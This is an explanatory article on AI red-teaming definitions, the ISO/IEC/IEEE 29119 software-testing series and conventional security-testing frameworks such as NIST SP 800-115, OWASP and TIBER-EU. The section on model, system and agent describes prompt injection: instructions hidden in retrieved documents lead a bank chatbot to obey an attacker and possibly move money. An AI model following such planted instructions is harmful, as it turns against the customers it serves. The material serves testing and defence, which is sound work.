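# AI red-teaming standards and their relation to ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 and security testing

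## The basic terms of red teaming and software testing

AI red teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system, with permission and under agreed rules, to find out how it can fail or do harm. A tester might try to talk a chatbot into explaining how to make a poison, or plant a document that changes how the chatbot treats the next person who uses it. Companies that build AI models run these tests before release, and governments, outside researchers and buyers of AI products run them too. Since 2023, standards bodies, government agencies and volunteer groups have written a growing number of documents on how to plan, run and report the tests.

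AI red-teaming standards borrow from two older fields, software testing and computer security. Software testing has a general series of standards, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the engineers' association IEEE. Security specialists have long broken into systems at the owner's request. The two fields often use different words for the same thing, and sometimes use the same word for opposite things.

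### Red teams before AI

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red team" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces represented Prussian forces and red pieces their opponents. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. The exercises were meant to expose weaknesses in a strategy before a real adversary did, according to WTOP's *Red teaming, the Cold War-era tactic now used to test cybersecurity defenses* (2026). After the attacks of September 2001, the US Department of Defense set up formal red team units, and an army school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to challenge assumptions and argue the contrary view, work that may not involve computers at all.

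The term "red team" became more concrete in computer security. The US National Security Agency used red teams in the 1980s to assess the security of classified systems, and in the 1990s companies hired "tiger teams" for much the same work. The CyberWire's *red teaming (noun)* defines the modern practice as "emulating known adversary behavior against an organization's actual defensive posture".

*What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, recounts how AI developers took the term "red-teaming" from cybersecurity. Less than a year after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise. Participants' results ranged from getting a chatbot to give a wrong answer to a mathematics problem to making it reveal a fake credit card number. A security tester would recognise the revealed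 card number as a finding, but the wrong answer is an ordinary defect, and including it shows that the term had already broadened beyond security.

Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking and that testing a finished product misses that purpose. They think red teaming should start before anyone builds anything, with questions such as whether a problem needs AI at all. The history they recount supports them, but the US government defines AI red teaming as a form of testing.

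### Official definitions of AI red teaming

The shortest official definition of AI red-teaming comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* defines the term as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The entry adds that testers often work in a controlled environment and with the AI's developers.

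President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, had a longer definition. It shares most of NIST's wording but adds that the testers use adversarial methods, and it gives examples of flaws, such as "harmful or discriminatory outputs". Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) restates this definition.

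A third definition, which emphasises security, comes from MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government. *AI Red Teaming* (2024), MITRE's memo to the incoming administration, describes red teaming as applying adversarial thinking to find exploitable vulnerabilities, so that the AI community can counter the threats in advance.

These definitions lead to different tests. Suppose a bank's chatbot gives worse mortgage advice to customers with foreign-sounding names, though nobody has attacked it and no data has leaked. Under the executive order's definition, this is a flaw that a red team should look for. Under MITRE's, it is at best a marginal case. The MITRE memo lists hallucination (false statements that a model produces) among the threats, but as something that "bad actors" could exploit. NIST's short definition leaves the matter open, since "flaws" could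 cover almost anything.

The definitions also do not settle who should do the testing. Under the definitions from NIST and the executive order, testers are expected to work with developers but need not be outsiders. MITRE wants independent parties to test high-risk systems before the US executive branch acquires them and while they are in use. Much practice falls between these positions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how OpenAI recruited 41 researchers and professionals to examine its GPT-4 model in fields from fairness to nuclear risk. These testers brought outside knowledge, but OpenAI chose them, so they were less independent than the testers MITRE wants.

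Definitions of red teaming also disagree on whether its purpose is to find flaws or to measure them. One successful attack is enough to find a flaw, but measurement requires a fixed set of attempts and a count of the successes. This gives an attack success rate, so 3 successes in 200 attempts is 1.5%. If a tester then adds variations of an attack that worked, the rate rises even though the system has not changed. The US definitions are about finding flaws. Part 8 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, a proposed specification for systems that take text and return text, lists red teaming among the methods for assessing quality, which is closer to measurement.

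"Adversarial testing" is often a synonym for red teaming, but it has a much narrower meaning in some older documents. In ISO/IEC's *Software and systems engineering* (2020), the part of the 29119 series on AI, it means testing a model with adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make the model give a wrong result with high confidence. This definition covers a picture with a few changed pixels but doesn't easily cover a persuasive prompt that gets a chatbot to break its rules.

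### Model, system and agent

The bank's chatbot is built around a **model**. ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 describes a model as the output of a machine-learning algorithm after training, which makes predictions from patterns in its input. A language model predicts text. On its own it is a large file of numbers, and customers never interact with it in that form.

Customers use a **system**, which consists of the model, a web page, the bank's standing instructions to the model, a log, and perhaps a filter that blocks certain replies. Now the bank adds document search. When a customer asks about overdraft fees, ordinary software looks up passages in the bank's files and pastes them into the model's input. The model's parameters are unchanged, but the system can now leak a document it should not have fetched.

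Then the bank connects the chatbot to tools that let it look up a balance, send an email or make a transfer, and it can take several such steps to finish one request. This makes it an **agent**, which people who test language models today usually take to mean a system that works through tools. The 2020 report defines a software agent more broadly, as a digital entity that perceives its environment and acts to achieve its goals, which would probably include a chess program.

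Each stage adds something an attacker can target. MITRE counts the whole AI-enabled system as the target, including its supply chain and the people who work with it. Majumdar and colleagues likewise separate "micro-level" red teaming of the model from "macro-level" red teaming of the system over its whole life, and complain that most current effort goes into the model alone. Even if red teaming finds no problems in the model, the agent that the bank built from it may still be vulnerable.

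**Prompt injection** is text in a model's input that gets the model to follow an attacker's instructions. The language model behind a bank's chatbot, for example, receives the bank's instructions, the customer's question and passages retrieved from documents as one run of text. It has no fully reliable way to distinguish instructions from material it should only read. An attacker can type instructions directly into the chat or hide them in a document that the search software later retrieves. In the second case, the victim may be a customer who typed nothing unusual. The attack can produce a bad answer, and if the chatbot can make transfers, money may be lost.

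### The vocabulary of software testing

*Software and systems engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2021), the second part of the 29119 series, defines a **test item** as the work product being tested. It can be a component, a whole system or a document such as a list of requirements. The bank could test the model, the search function or the complete agent, and a report that doesn't identify which one the testers attacked is hard to use.

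A **test case** is a "set of preconditions, inputs and expected results" for one check. For the bank's agent it might look like this:

- Precondition: customer A has logged in, and the document search is on.
- Input: a request for customer B's latest statement.
- Expected result: a refusal that contains none of B's data.

The **expected result** is the observable behaviour that testers predict under those conditions, based on the specification or another source. "The chatbot respects privacy" would not qualify, because nobody can observe it. Testers run the case, record the actual result and compare it with the expected one to decide whether the case passes or fails.

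A **test oracle** is whatever testers use to decide whether a test passed or failed. It is often a specification, but it can also be a similar program or a human expert. For the statement request, a simple text search for B's account number is mostly sufficient. For a customer who asks whether to stop paying the mortgage, no specification gives the right answer, and two competent advisers might disagree about the reply. Testers call this difficulty the test oracle problem, and ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 treats it as the main challenge in testing AI-based systems. Many such systems are also non-deterministic, so the same input from the same starting state can produce different outputs. The chatbot may refuse the statement request on Monday and grant it on Tuesday, so a single pass is weak evidence that it will keep refusing.

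**Coverage** is the share of specified items that a set of tests has exercised:

coverage = (items exercised ÷ items specified) × 100%

If the bank wrote 40 requirements and its tests exercise 30 of them, coverage of requirements is 75%. Coverage can also be measured for lines of code or the branches a program can take. Even full coverage doesn't mean that testers have tried every combination of inputs and preconditions, which is impossible in nearly all non-trivial cases, according to ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software and systems engineering* (2022), the first part of the series. Coverage of attacks on a chatbot is harder to measure than coverage of code because nobody has a complete list of the ways to deceive a language model. Any figure therefore depends on who drew up the list of attacks.

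**Verification** is checking whether a product meets its written requirements, and **validation** is checking whether it does what its users need. A chatbot that refuses every request about a second person's account may pass verification but fail validation, because couples with joint accounts cannot use it. US agencies group both under TEVV (testing, evaluation, verification and validation). Machine-learning engineers also use "validation" differently. Their "validation data" is the data they use to compare candidate models while tuning them.

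Security teams and software testers use other terms differently too. A security team typically uses "incident" to mean a breach or an attempted one, while 29119 uses it for any anomalous or unexpected event, and its **incident report** is what most programmers would call a bug report. "False positive" is more confusing, because a security scanner produces one when it reports a weakness that does not exist. In the 2020 report on AI, "positive" means a pass, so a false positive is a failure that the test missed.

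ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 defines security testing as evaluating how well a test item and its data are protected from unauthorised people and systems while remaining available to authorised ones. A customer who logs in properly and coaxes instructions for a poison out of a bank's chatbot has not gained unauthorised access. A large part of AI red teaming therefore falls outside this definition and has to fit elsewhere in the standard.

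### Scans, penetration tests and red-team exercises

Within computer security, "red team" refers to one of several kinds of test, and the most demanding. Buyers and sellers do not always respect the boundaries, but the usual distinctions are these:

| | Vulnerability scan | Penetration test | Red-team exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | List known weaknesses | Show which weaknesses an attacker could really use, and where they lead | Reach a set objective, such as the payment system, and see whether anyone notices |
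| Scope | Whatever machines and programs an automated tool can reach | A defined system, with limits in writing | Much of the organisation, often including staff and buildings |
| What the defenders know | Everything, as they often run the scan themselves | Usually the target and the dates | Usually nothing, apart from a few managers |

The last row explains much of the difference. WTOP describes authorised hackers who enter a company's network, move from system to system and leave unnoticed. Their going unnoticed is a serious finding about the company's defenders in a red-team exercise, but in a penetration test it may mean only that the defenders knew the date and stood aside. A red-team exercise that copies the methods of real attackers against live systems is a threat-led test.

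Going by the table, much AI red teaming looks more like a penetration test. The developers know about it, the target is often a single model, and there are no defenders on duty whose reactions could be observed. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red teams should adopt more practices from cybersecurity red teams, including imitating realistic adversaries and setting formal rules of engagement, a written agreement on what testers may attack, by what means, at what times, and when they must stop. The paper also points out one difference from cybersecurity, which is that AI systems often contain bugs that nobody can patch, and this changes what testers should do with a finding.

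### Kinds of document and their authority

An **international standard** has the broadest formal agreement behind it. Under the directives of ISO/IEC (2026), national standards bodies vote on the final draft, which passes if two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count.

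A committee can publish a **technical specification** when its subject is still under development. Approval also requires two-thirds of the participating members who vote, but the limit on negative votes from everyone else does not apply, and competing specifications may coexist. ISO publishes them for immediate use and to collect feedback, with the idea that they may later become full standards. Part 2 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), on applying 29119 to AI systems, is a technical specification. So is Part 7, the draft on red teaming, which was at an early stage in April 2025.

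A **technical report** needs only a simple majority and carries the least weight. Under the current directives, it may contain information but not requirements, recommendations or permissions, so an organisation cannot conform to it. The 2020 report on testing AI is a technical report. A full standard can also be purely informative, as Part 1 of 29119 is. Parts 2, 3 and 4 contain requirements for anyone who wants to claim conformance. ISO/IEC/IEEE also allow "tailored conformance", which lets users leave out some requirements if they describe and justify the omissions.

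The documents are not compulsory in themselves. ISO (2019) tells its own committees that its standards are voluntary and that the law takes precedence over them. The standards gain legal force when a legislature, regulator or customer writes them into a law or contract.

An agency writes a **government guide**, often after public comment but without an international vote. The guide is advisory unless a law or an order makes it binding. Purchasing rules are one way to do this. MITRE urged the US government to have NIST develop standards that would make AI red teaming mandatory for government contractors. Volunteers and companies write **community guides**. The best known in this field come from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project. They have only as much authority as their readers grant them, but they are free to read, whereas ISO charges 159 Swiss francs for its 34-page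 2025 specification on testing AI.

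## ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, the general standard for software testing

ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 is a series of standards on how to organise, carry out and record software testing. Its publishers intend it for any organisation and any kind of software. The first three parts came out in 2013 and the fourth in 2015, and all four are now in their second editions:

- Part 1, *General concepts* (2022), explains the vocabulary and ideas behind the other parts.
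- Part 2, *Test processes* (2021), sets out the work of testing, from company policy down to a single test run.
- Part 3, *Test documentation* (2021), has templates for the records that this work produces.
- Part 4, *Test techniques* (2021), describes ways of choosing test cases. It grew out of an older British standard, BS 7925-2.

ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 (ISO, 2025) applies these four parts to AI systems. A draft document in the same family covers red teaming.

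### The eight test processes

Part 2 divides testing into eight processes on three levels: one for the whole organisation, three for managing a testing effort and four for running the tests. For each process, ISO (2021) gives a purpose, the intended outcomes and the tasks that lead to them. The draft of ISO/IEC 33063 (ISO, 2026), a standard for assessors who rate how well a company tests, covers the same eight processes and lists what each produces.

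The **organisational test process** uses a company's general needs and feedback from its projects to produce two documents that apply to all its projects. The test policy, which comes from executives, explains why the company tests and what testing should achieve. The organisational test practices describe how testers should do the work. A company may have several versions of the practices, such as one for mobile apps and one for safety-critical systems. The process also includes checking whether projects follow the documents and updating them when necessary.

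**Test strategy and planning** takes place at the management level. The planner uses the project's development plan, its requirements and stakeholders' views to list the risks that testing could reduce. ISO separates product risks, such as a refund function that pays out too much, from project risks, such as a shortage of testers. The planner then chooses tests to match the risks, decides when testing will count as complete, estimates the time and staff needed, and gets the stakeholders to agree. The resulting test plan includes the test strategy. ISO recommends this risk-based approach because it directs effort to the most important features.

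In **test monitoring and control**, a manager compares progress with the plan, looks for new risks and orders corrections, which may include changing the criteria for completion. The manager works from the plan and the measures of progress they have chosen, and produces a series of test status reports. This process also includes the decision to stop testing, which requires approval.

**Test completion** uses the test plan, test results, status reports and incident reports as inputs. Testers archive scripts and data that others could reuse, return the test environment to an agreed state and hold a meeting on lessons learned. They then write a test completion report and get it approved.

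The other four processes deal with dynamic testing, which means running the software. (Reading code or requirements without running anything is static testing.) **Test design and implementation** takes in the test basis, the information from which testers design their tests. This is often a written specification, but ISO also accepts an undocumented understanding of how the software should behave. The work has four steps:

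1. Create a test model, a representation of the test item that brings out what needs testing. It can be a diagram of the states an order passes through, or just a list of requirements.
2. Identify the coverage items, the features of the model that the tests should exercise, such as each state in the diagram.
3. Derive test cases that exercise those items.
4. Arrange the test cases into test procedures, in an order that respects their preconditions.

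Testers record which requirement led to each test model, coverage item, test case and procedure, so they can trace a failure back to the requirement it violates. They also list the data and equipment the tests will need. In the second edition, ISO replaced the first edition's "test conditions" with test models after feedback that users had trouble with the older term.

In **test environment and data management**, the people responsible use those lists of needs to set up the machines, software and test data. They report when everything is ready and keep it in working order. They may also log defects in the environment itself, which helps testers avoid blaming the product for a broken test server.

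In **test execution**, testers run the procedures in the prepared environment and mark each case as a pass or a fail. The outputs are the results and a test execution log.

**Test incident reporting** produces incident reports from test results. An unexpected result may need a formal report, a fix without a report, or no action. When retesting something that failed earlier, the tester updates the existing report and opens a new one only if there is a different problem.

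Part 2 ends with reporting the defect and has no process for repairing it. ISO's draft for assessors takes a repair process from a withdrawn standard, on the grounds that product quality cannot improve without one. IEEE also lists a separate 2026 standard on incident management, ISO/IEC/IEEE 23612.

A team repeats most of the eight processes during a project rather than working through them once in order. If it tests individual components, then the complete system, and also runs a reliability test, it plans, designs, runs and reports each separately. An assessor may find good planning for the component tests and poor planning for the reliability test.

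### Test documents

In Part 3, ISO (2021) provides a template for each main output of the eight processes. Besides the policy, practices, plan and reports already mentioned, there are specifications for test models, test cases and test procedures, lists of requirements for data and environments, and reports on whether these are ready. Four of the documents matter most to someone who wants to know what a team tested and what it found:

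| Document | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Test plan | Context of testing, assumptions and constraints, stakeholders, communication, risk register, test strategy, activities and estimates, staffing, schedule |
| Test execution log | For each entry: an identifier, date and time, description, impact |
| Incident report | Timing, originator, context, description, the originator's view of severity and priority, risk, status |
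| Test completion report | Summary of the testing, deviations from the plan, evaluation against the completion criteria, factors that blocked progress, measures, residual risks, deliverables, reusable material, lessons learned |

The log records the whole run, and an incident report describes a single event that needs investigation. The completion report's entries on deviations and residual risks are especially useful to an outsider because they show what the team meant to test but didn't, and which risks remain.

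Each document also needs an identifier, an issuing organisation, someone with authority to approve it and a history of changes. ISO accepts various formats, including spreadsheets, mind maps and photographs of whiteboards. The draft that ISO (2020) circulated for comment includes sample incident reports from two invented companies, Agile Corporation and Traditional Ltd, to show that teams with different habits can use the same template.

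### Three families of test techniques

Part 4 groups its techniques by whether the tester gets ideas for test cases from the specification, the code or experience. It has twelve headings for specification-based techniques, seven for structure-based ones and one for experience-based techniques (ISO, 2021).

In **specification-based**, or black-box, techniques, the tester starts from what the software should do and looks only at inputs and outputs. In equivalence partitioning, the tester divides inputs into groups that the software should treat alike and tries at least one from each group. Boundary value analysis tests the edges of those groups. State transition testing follows an item as it moves between states, such as an order that a customer pays for, receives and returns.

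Metamorphic testing, another specification-based technique, is useful when a tester cannot work out the right answer for a single input. The tester instead checks how the answer changes when the input changes. If a shop approves a 40-dollar refund on an order, it should also approve a 30-dollar refund on an identical order, and the tester can check this without knowing the shop's refund limit.

**Structure-based** techniques, also called white-box techniques, use the software's internal structure, usually its code, to design tests. In statement testing, testers try to run every executable statement, and in branch testing they try to follow every route the program can take at a decision. Both techniques give a coverage percentage, but testers need access to the code.

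**Experience-based** techniques rely on what testers know about past failures. The only one in Part 4 is error guessing. A tester who has seen payment systems fail might ask for a negative refund, or press the refund button twice in quick succession. Testers can also draw on a database of defects or a catalogue of common bugs.

### A worked example: the refund limit

Suppose an online shop has a written requirement that its refund function approve refunds of up to and including 100 dollars and refuse larger ones. If the requirement mentioned only "a limit of 100 dollars", the tester couldn't write an expected result for a refund of exactly 100 dollars without first asking whether it is allowed.

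The test model has two equivalence partitions. The function should approve amounts from 0.01 to 100.00 dollars and refuse amounts from 100.01 dollars upwards. Boundary value analysis puts the tests where the partitions meet. Since the smallest step is one cent, the tester chooses 99.99, 100.00 and 100.01 as coverage items and writes a test case for each. All three test cases have the precondition that a customer has paid 150 dollars for an order and has not yet had a refund.

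| Test case | Input | Expected result | Actual result | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refund of 99.99 dollars | Approved | Approved | Pass |
| 2 | Refund of 100.00 dollars | Approved | Refused | Fail |
| 3 | Refund of 100.01 dollars | Refused | Refused | Pass |

The test procedure has to reset the order after each case. An approved refund of 99.99 dollars leaves only 50.01 dollars on the order, so without a reset the function could correctly refuse the next request for a reason unrelated to the limit.

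The tester notes the failure in the execution log and opens an incident report:

- Timing: 3 March, 14:05.
- Originator: the tester's name.
- Context: test case 2, version 2.3 of the refund function, on the test server.
- Description: the function refused a refund of 100.00 dollars, which the requirement allows.
- Severity: moderate, as it affects only one amount.
- Priority: high, as the release is next week.
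- Risk: customers do not get refunds that the shop has promised them.
- Status: open.

A programmer finds that the code approves only amounts less than 100 dollars, when it should also approve exactly 100 dollars. After the programmer fixes it, the tester repeats case 2, which 29119 calls retesting. The tester also repeats cases 1 and 3 to check that the change has not broken anything else, which is regression testing. If all three pass, the tester closes the incident.

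Branch testing alone could have missed this defect. The code has one decision with two branches, and testing refunds of $99.99 and $100.01 would cover both. Both tests would pass and branch coverage would be 100%, but the defect would remain. A good set of tests therefore usually draws on more than one family of techniques.

This example is easy to test under 29119 because the requirement defines one correct answer for every amount, and the function always returns the same answer for the same amount.

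### Exploratory testing and security testing

The refund tests are scripted, because the tester wrote down the procedure before running them. In exploratory testing, testers design and run tests as they go, guided by their experience and the results so far. A red-teamer who rewords each prompt based on the chatbot's last reply is doing exploratory testing. Part 1 describes exploratory testing as a search for hidden properties of software, which may be harmless on their own but can interfere with other properties and cause a failure.

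Part 4 does not list exploratory testing as a technique. ISO reserves that word for methods of deriving test cases, and classes exploratory testing as a practice that can use any of them. In Part 2, ISO acknowledges that exploratory testers may struggle to meet all the requirements for test design. A company that does both scripted and exploratory testing can claim full conformance for the scripted tests and run the exploratory ones as "additional informal tests". The series allows exploratory testing but gives it a lower status, which is awkward for red teams that find most flaws by improvising.

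Security testing is one of several test types in 29119, alongside usability and performance testing. It follows the same processes as the other types and can have its own test plan. Part 4 has no heading specific to security, although techniques such as random testing can reveal weaknesses in how a program handles unexpected input. Part 1 also defines fuzz testing, which involves feeding software large volumes of random data, and mentions "test attacks", a form of experience-based testing that can target security problems.

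The test plan template has no separate heading for permission to attack a system, which is central to rules of engagement. A security team could record this permission under "assumptions and constraints". It could also use suspension criteria, which Part 1 defines as criteria for temporarily stopping some or all of the testing. So the series can help a security team plan and keep records, but the team has to get its attacks and legal authority elsewhere.

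### Full and tailored conformance

An organisation that claims to conform to Part 2 must declare which processes the claim covers and whether its conformance is full or tailored. Full conformance can be *to tasks*, which means carrying out every required activity and task in the chosen processes, or *to outcomes*, which means achieving all the required results by any method. ISO offers the second form to organisations with innovative ways of working.

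Even conformance to outcomes can be difficult for exploratory testers, because the outcomes of test design include a test model, a set of coverage items and test procedures, and a tester who improvises may have none of these. A team that works this way would probably have to claim tailored conformance and justify what it leaves out. For documents, the 2020 draft of Part 3 also requires the organisation to consider the risks of each omission and get the relevant stakeholders to agree.

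Part 4 is more lenient because an organisation can claim full conformance for a single technique. The shop could claim it for boundary value analysis alone if it met all the requirements for that technique and for measuring its coverage. A buyer therefore learns very little from a supplier's statement that it "conforms to 29119" unless the statement specifies the part, the processes or techniques, and the kind of conformance. Even then, the statement only describes how the supplier tests, so the product may still be poor.

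### The "Stop 29119" petition

In August 2014, a group of testers started a petition to have ISO suspend publication of the series. The International Society for Software Testing led the campaign, and the tester James Christie attacked the standard in a talk at the CAST 2014 conference. InfoQ (2014) described the testing community's reaction as largely negative. Only the first three parts had been published at that point, according to Bloor's *A storm about testing* (2014).

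Many of the critics objected to the paperwork. The blog post *Signing the ISO 29119 Petition and the Tester's Manifesto* (2014) argues that 29119 is "fundamentally" a standard for documenting testing and covers little of what skilled testers do. In a question-and-answer page on the testing blog DevelopSense, opponents call it "an overstructured process model" with "negligible content on actual testing". This criticism was stronger in 2014, because Part 4, which contains the techniques, had not yet appeared. But Part 4 does not fully address it, because only one of its twenty headings concerns testers' experience.

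Some critics also suspected a commercial motive. TechWell's *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love ISO 29119* (2014) predicted that an expensive and complicated standard would create an industry of compliance and training, though it did not accuse anyone of bad intentions. Bloor put the price of the documents at about 120 pounds at the time. ISO (2021) now charges 227 Swiss francs for Part 4 alone.

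Slashdot reported that some testers wondered how ISO could claim consensus on the standard without their input, and that the tester James Bach suspected that leaving critics out had made agreement easier. Stuart Reid, who led the working group, replied on 8 September 2014 that big business was not in control. He said the seven editors, who did most of the work, came from a government department, a charity, a university and three consultancies, two of them small, and that one editor was semi-retired. Michael Bolton, a testing consultant who quotes the reply on DevelopSense, answered that Reid had misread the objection. Reid's account of the editors shows that large companies did not dominate the editing, but leaves open whether the wider profession agreed to the standard.

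Banks, who sat on the British panel that follows the working group, urged the critics in *ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 Faces Objections* to take their objections to their national standards bodies. This was the formal way to influence the text, since those bodies vote on ISO standards. It would not have satisfied critics such as Iain McCowatt, who thought that testing varies too much to standardise at all.

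The third dispute concerned testers' freedom to explore. Banks lists several objections, including the fear that the standard would discourage testers from experimenting and trying unconventional methods. Bolton argued similarly on DevelopSense that standards suit physical parts and communication protocols, which have to fit together, but that testing needs variation. The current editions partly meet this concern by explicitly supporting unscripted testing, but their conformance rules still favour teams that write their tests down first.

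Supporters could reply that the standard is voluntary, but opponents worried that someone would mandate it. *ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 The New International Software Testing Standards* (Reid, 2013), a set of slides from the year before the petition, describes standards as guidelines that are not compulsory "unless mandated by an individual or an organization". The opponents expected lawyers and auditors to ask testers why they had not followed an internationally agreed standard, and wanted a public record of opposition to point to. Their worry was reasonable, because Part 2 provides for organisations that impose the standard on suppliers as a condition of trade.

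The petition also drew criticism from outside the working group. *Book burners threaten (old) new testing standard* (2014), an article in the trade magazine *Professional Tester*, was hostile to the petition, but also expressed concern that too many committees had already damaged the standard and that it might be obsolete before it was finished.

ISO published Part 4 anyway in 2015. The 2022 edition of Part 1 removed the concept of "test sub-processes" as too complex and shortened the explanations of other concepts. The eight processes and the document templates remain.

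## How security testing of ordinary computer systems is done

Security specialists have their own manuals for methods of attack and permission to use them, neither of which ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 covers. In the United States, they usually start with Special Publication 800-115, which NIST wrote for federal agencies but anyone may use.

### NIST SP 800-115

*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) describes three ways to assess security: testing, examination (reading documents, settings and logs) and interviews. It defines testing, much as a software tester would, as exercising something under specified conditions to compare its actual behaviour with its expected behaviour.

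The guide replaced an older one on network testing. NIST does not appear to have revised it since 2008, and the publications it listed for October and November 2026 include no new version. The guide's age is most obvious in an appendix on toolkits that run from a CD, but the process it describes is still recognisable.

An assessment has three phases. In planning, the organisation decides what to assess and which threats matter. During execution, the team looks for vulnerabilities and confirms them where appropriate. In the post-execution phase, it works out their root causes, recommends fixes and writes a report.

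Scarfone and colleagues also sort the techniques into three classes, which carry increasing risk for the system:

- **Review techniques** include reading documents, logs and firewall rules, and passively watching network traffic. The risk is minimal.
- **Target identification and analysis** means finding machines, the services they run and their likely weaknesses, usually with automated scanners. The risk is moderate.
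- **Target vulnerability validation** means proving that a weakness is real, by cracking passwords, tricking staff or running a penetration test. The risk is high, because testers use real attacks.

Teams usually combine the classes. Scanners report many weaknesses that do not exist, so someone has to check the results, and penetration testers need the scanners' list of targets before they can start.

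A penetration test has its own cycle of four stages:

1. Planning: the testers and management agree on goals and rules. Nobody touches the system yet.
2. Discovery: the testers collect machine names, addresses and software versions, and compare them with databases of known vulnerabilities.
3. Attack: they try to exploit what they have found.
4. Reporting: this runs alongside the other three stages, from the written rules through the logs to the final report.

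The attack stage leads back to discovery. A tester who breaks into a web server may find a password there, use it to gain administrator rights, and then see machines that were invisible from outside. Testers then repeat both stages on those machines, so they can't write out the whole procedure in advance.

The organisation also chooses where the testers start and who knows about them. They can begin outside the network with little more than a list of addresses, or inside it with an ordinary employee's access. If the same team does both, it usually starts outside, before it learns anything an outsider would not know. IT staff know about an overt test, but only senior management knows about a covert one, so a covert test can show how staff respond to an attack. Covert tests cost more and find fewer vulnerabilities, because the testers work slowly to avoid detection and normally take the easiest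 way in.

### Rules of engagement

Breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in most countries, so penetration testers need written authority. An organisation's own policies usually forbid attacks on its systems too, and the rules of engagement lift that ban for the test. The template that Scarfone and colleagues provide has seven parts:

| Part | What the parties write down |
|---|---|
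| Introduction | Purpose, scope, assumptions, risks |
| Logistics | Names of testers and contacts, schedule, locations, equipment and tools |
| Communication | Meetings, and what to do about an incident during the test |
| Targets | Systems the testers may attack, and an "exclude list" of those they may not |
| Execution | Permitted and forbidden activities, and how to store and destroy the data collected |
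| Reporting | Contents and frequency of reports |
| Signatures | At least the leader of the test team and the organisation's senior management |

The list of systems excluded from testing might include a payroll database that the organisation cannot risk losing. If another company hosts some of the systems, that company usually must also consent in writing.

The entry on incidents is there in case the testers crash something important or come across a real intruder. The parties agree beforehand on when the test must stop, whom to call and how it can resume.

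Testers keep a log of every action, with the date and time, the tester's name, the source and target machines, the tool, the command and any comments. With this log, the organisation can tell the testers' actions from a real attacker's, and the testers can defend themselves if someone blames them for an unrelated fault.

### PTES, OSSTMM and the OWASP guide

*The Penetration Testing Execution Standard* (PTES), a community guide by experienced testers, adds detail on the agreement between tester and client. Its contents list includes payment terms, emergency contacts, "scope creep" and the pretexts that testers may use to trick staff. *Pre-engagement Interactions*, the chapter on this stage, advises clients that a test should identify business risk, not be a contest to see whether the tester can "hack" them. PTES also has separate stages for threat modelling before the attack and for what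 testers do after they get in. An announced second version would add levels of intensity, so that a client could specify how sophisticated an adversary to imitate.

The *Open Source Security Testing Methodology Manual* (OSSTMM) has a wider scope and tries to measure security. Its publisher is ISECOM, a non-profit institute that Pete Herzog founded in 2001. According to Linux Pro Magazine's *OSSTMM 3.0 Released*, the third version covers five "channels" through which an attacker might come: physical, data network, wireless, telecommunications and human. In *OSSTMM 3* (2010), ISECOM promises "verified facts" instead of best practice and anecdote, and combines the results into a single score, the rav. Albrecht and Jensen (2020), in *The Vacuity of the Open Source Security Testing Methodology Manual*, call the rav "an empty abstraction" because they reject the idea that security is a quantity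 an organisation can have more or less of. Their objection is to the score, and a team could still use the five channels as a reminder to test more than the network.

OWASP's *Web Security Testing Guide* covers only web applications, so it is narrower than the other manuals, and it is the closest to a catalogue of test cases. Each test has an identifier. For example, WSTG-v42-INFO-02 is the second test on information gathering in version 4.2. OWASP advises writers to include the version because the numbering can change. Version 4.2, released in December 2020, added a statement of objectives to every test, according to OWASP's *Releases*. When a report cites these identifiers, the client can see which checks the testers made, which is harder to work out from a general description of a penetration test. OWASP is working on version 5.0.

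### Threat-led tests in the EU's financial sector

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, requires a more demanding kind of test, called a threat-led test, of large financial companies that regulators select. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the detailed rules. The EU's legislators required these rules to follow TIBER-EU, a voluntary framework that the European Central Bank (ECB) published in 2018. TIBER-EU explains how to carry out the tests that DORA and the regulation require.

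The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) presents threat-led tests as an improvement on penetration tests because they cover the whole company, including its staff and procedures.

By default, the rules cover:

- systemically important banks;
- payment companies that handled more than 150 billion euros of transactions in each of the previous two years;
- central securities depositories and central counterparties, which hold securities and guarantee trades;
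- the largest trading venues and insurers.

Regulators can exempt a company whose risk does not justify a test, or add a company that is not on the list. Selected companies must run a test at least every three years, although the ECB can change the interval for the banks it supervises, according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025).

A test takes many months:

| Stage | Timing |
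|---|---|
| Preparation | First documents within 3 months of the regulator's notice, and the scope within 6 months |
| Threat intelligence | Typically about 4 weeks |
| Attack | At least 12 weeks |
| Attackers' report | Within 4 weeks of the end of the attack |
| Defenders' report and joint replay | Within 10 weeks of the end of the attack |
| Summary report and remediation plan | Within 8 weeks of the regulator's notice that the two earlier reports contain the required information |

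During preparation, the company appoints a control team to manage the test. The European Commission wants this team to be as small as possible. Normally, only the control team, the management body, the regulator, the testers and the intelligence provider know of the test, and they refer to it by a code name. The company keeps the test secret from its defenders, or blue team, because people who expect an attack are more alert than usual. If a defender notices the testers, the control team has to keep the response from escalating and propose a way to continue in secret.

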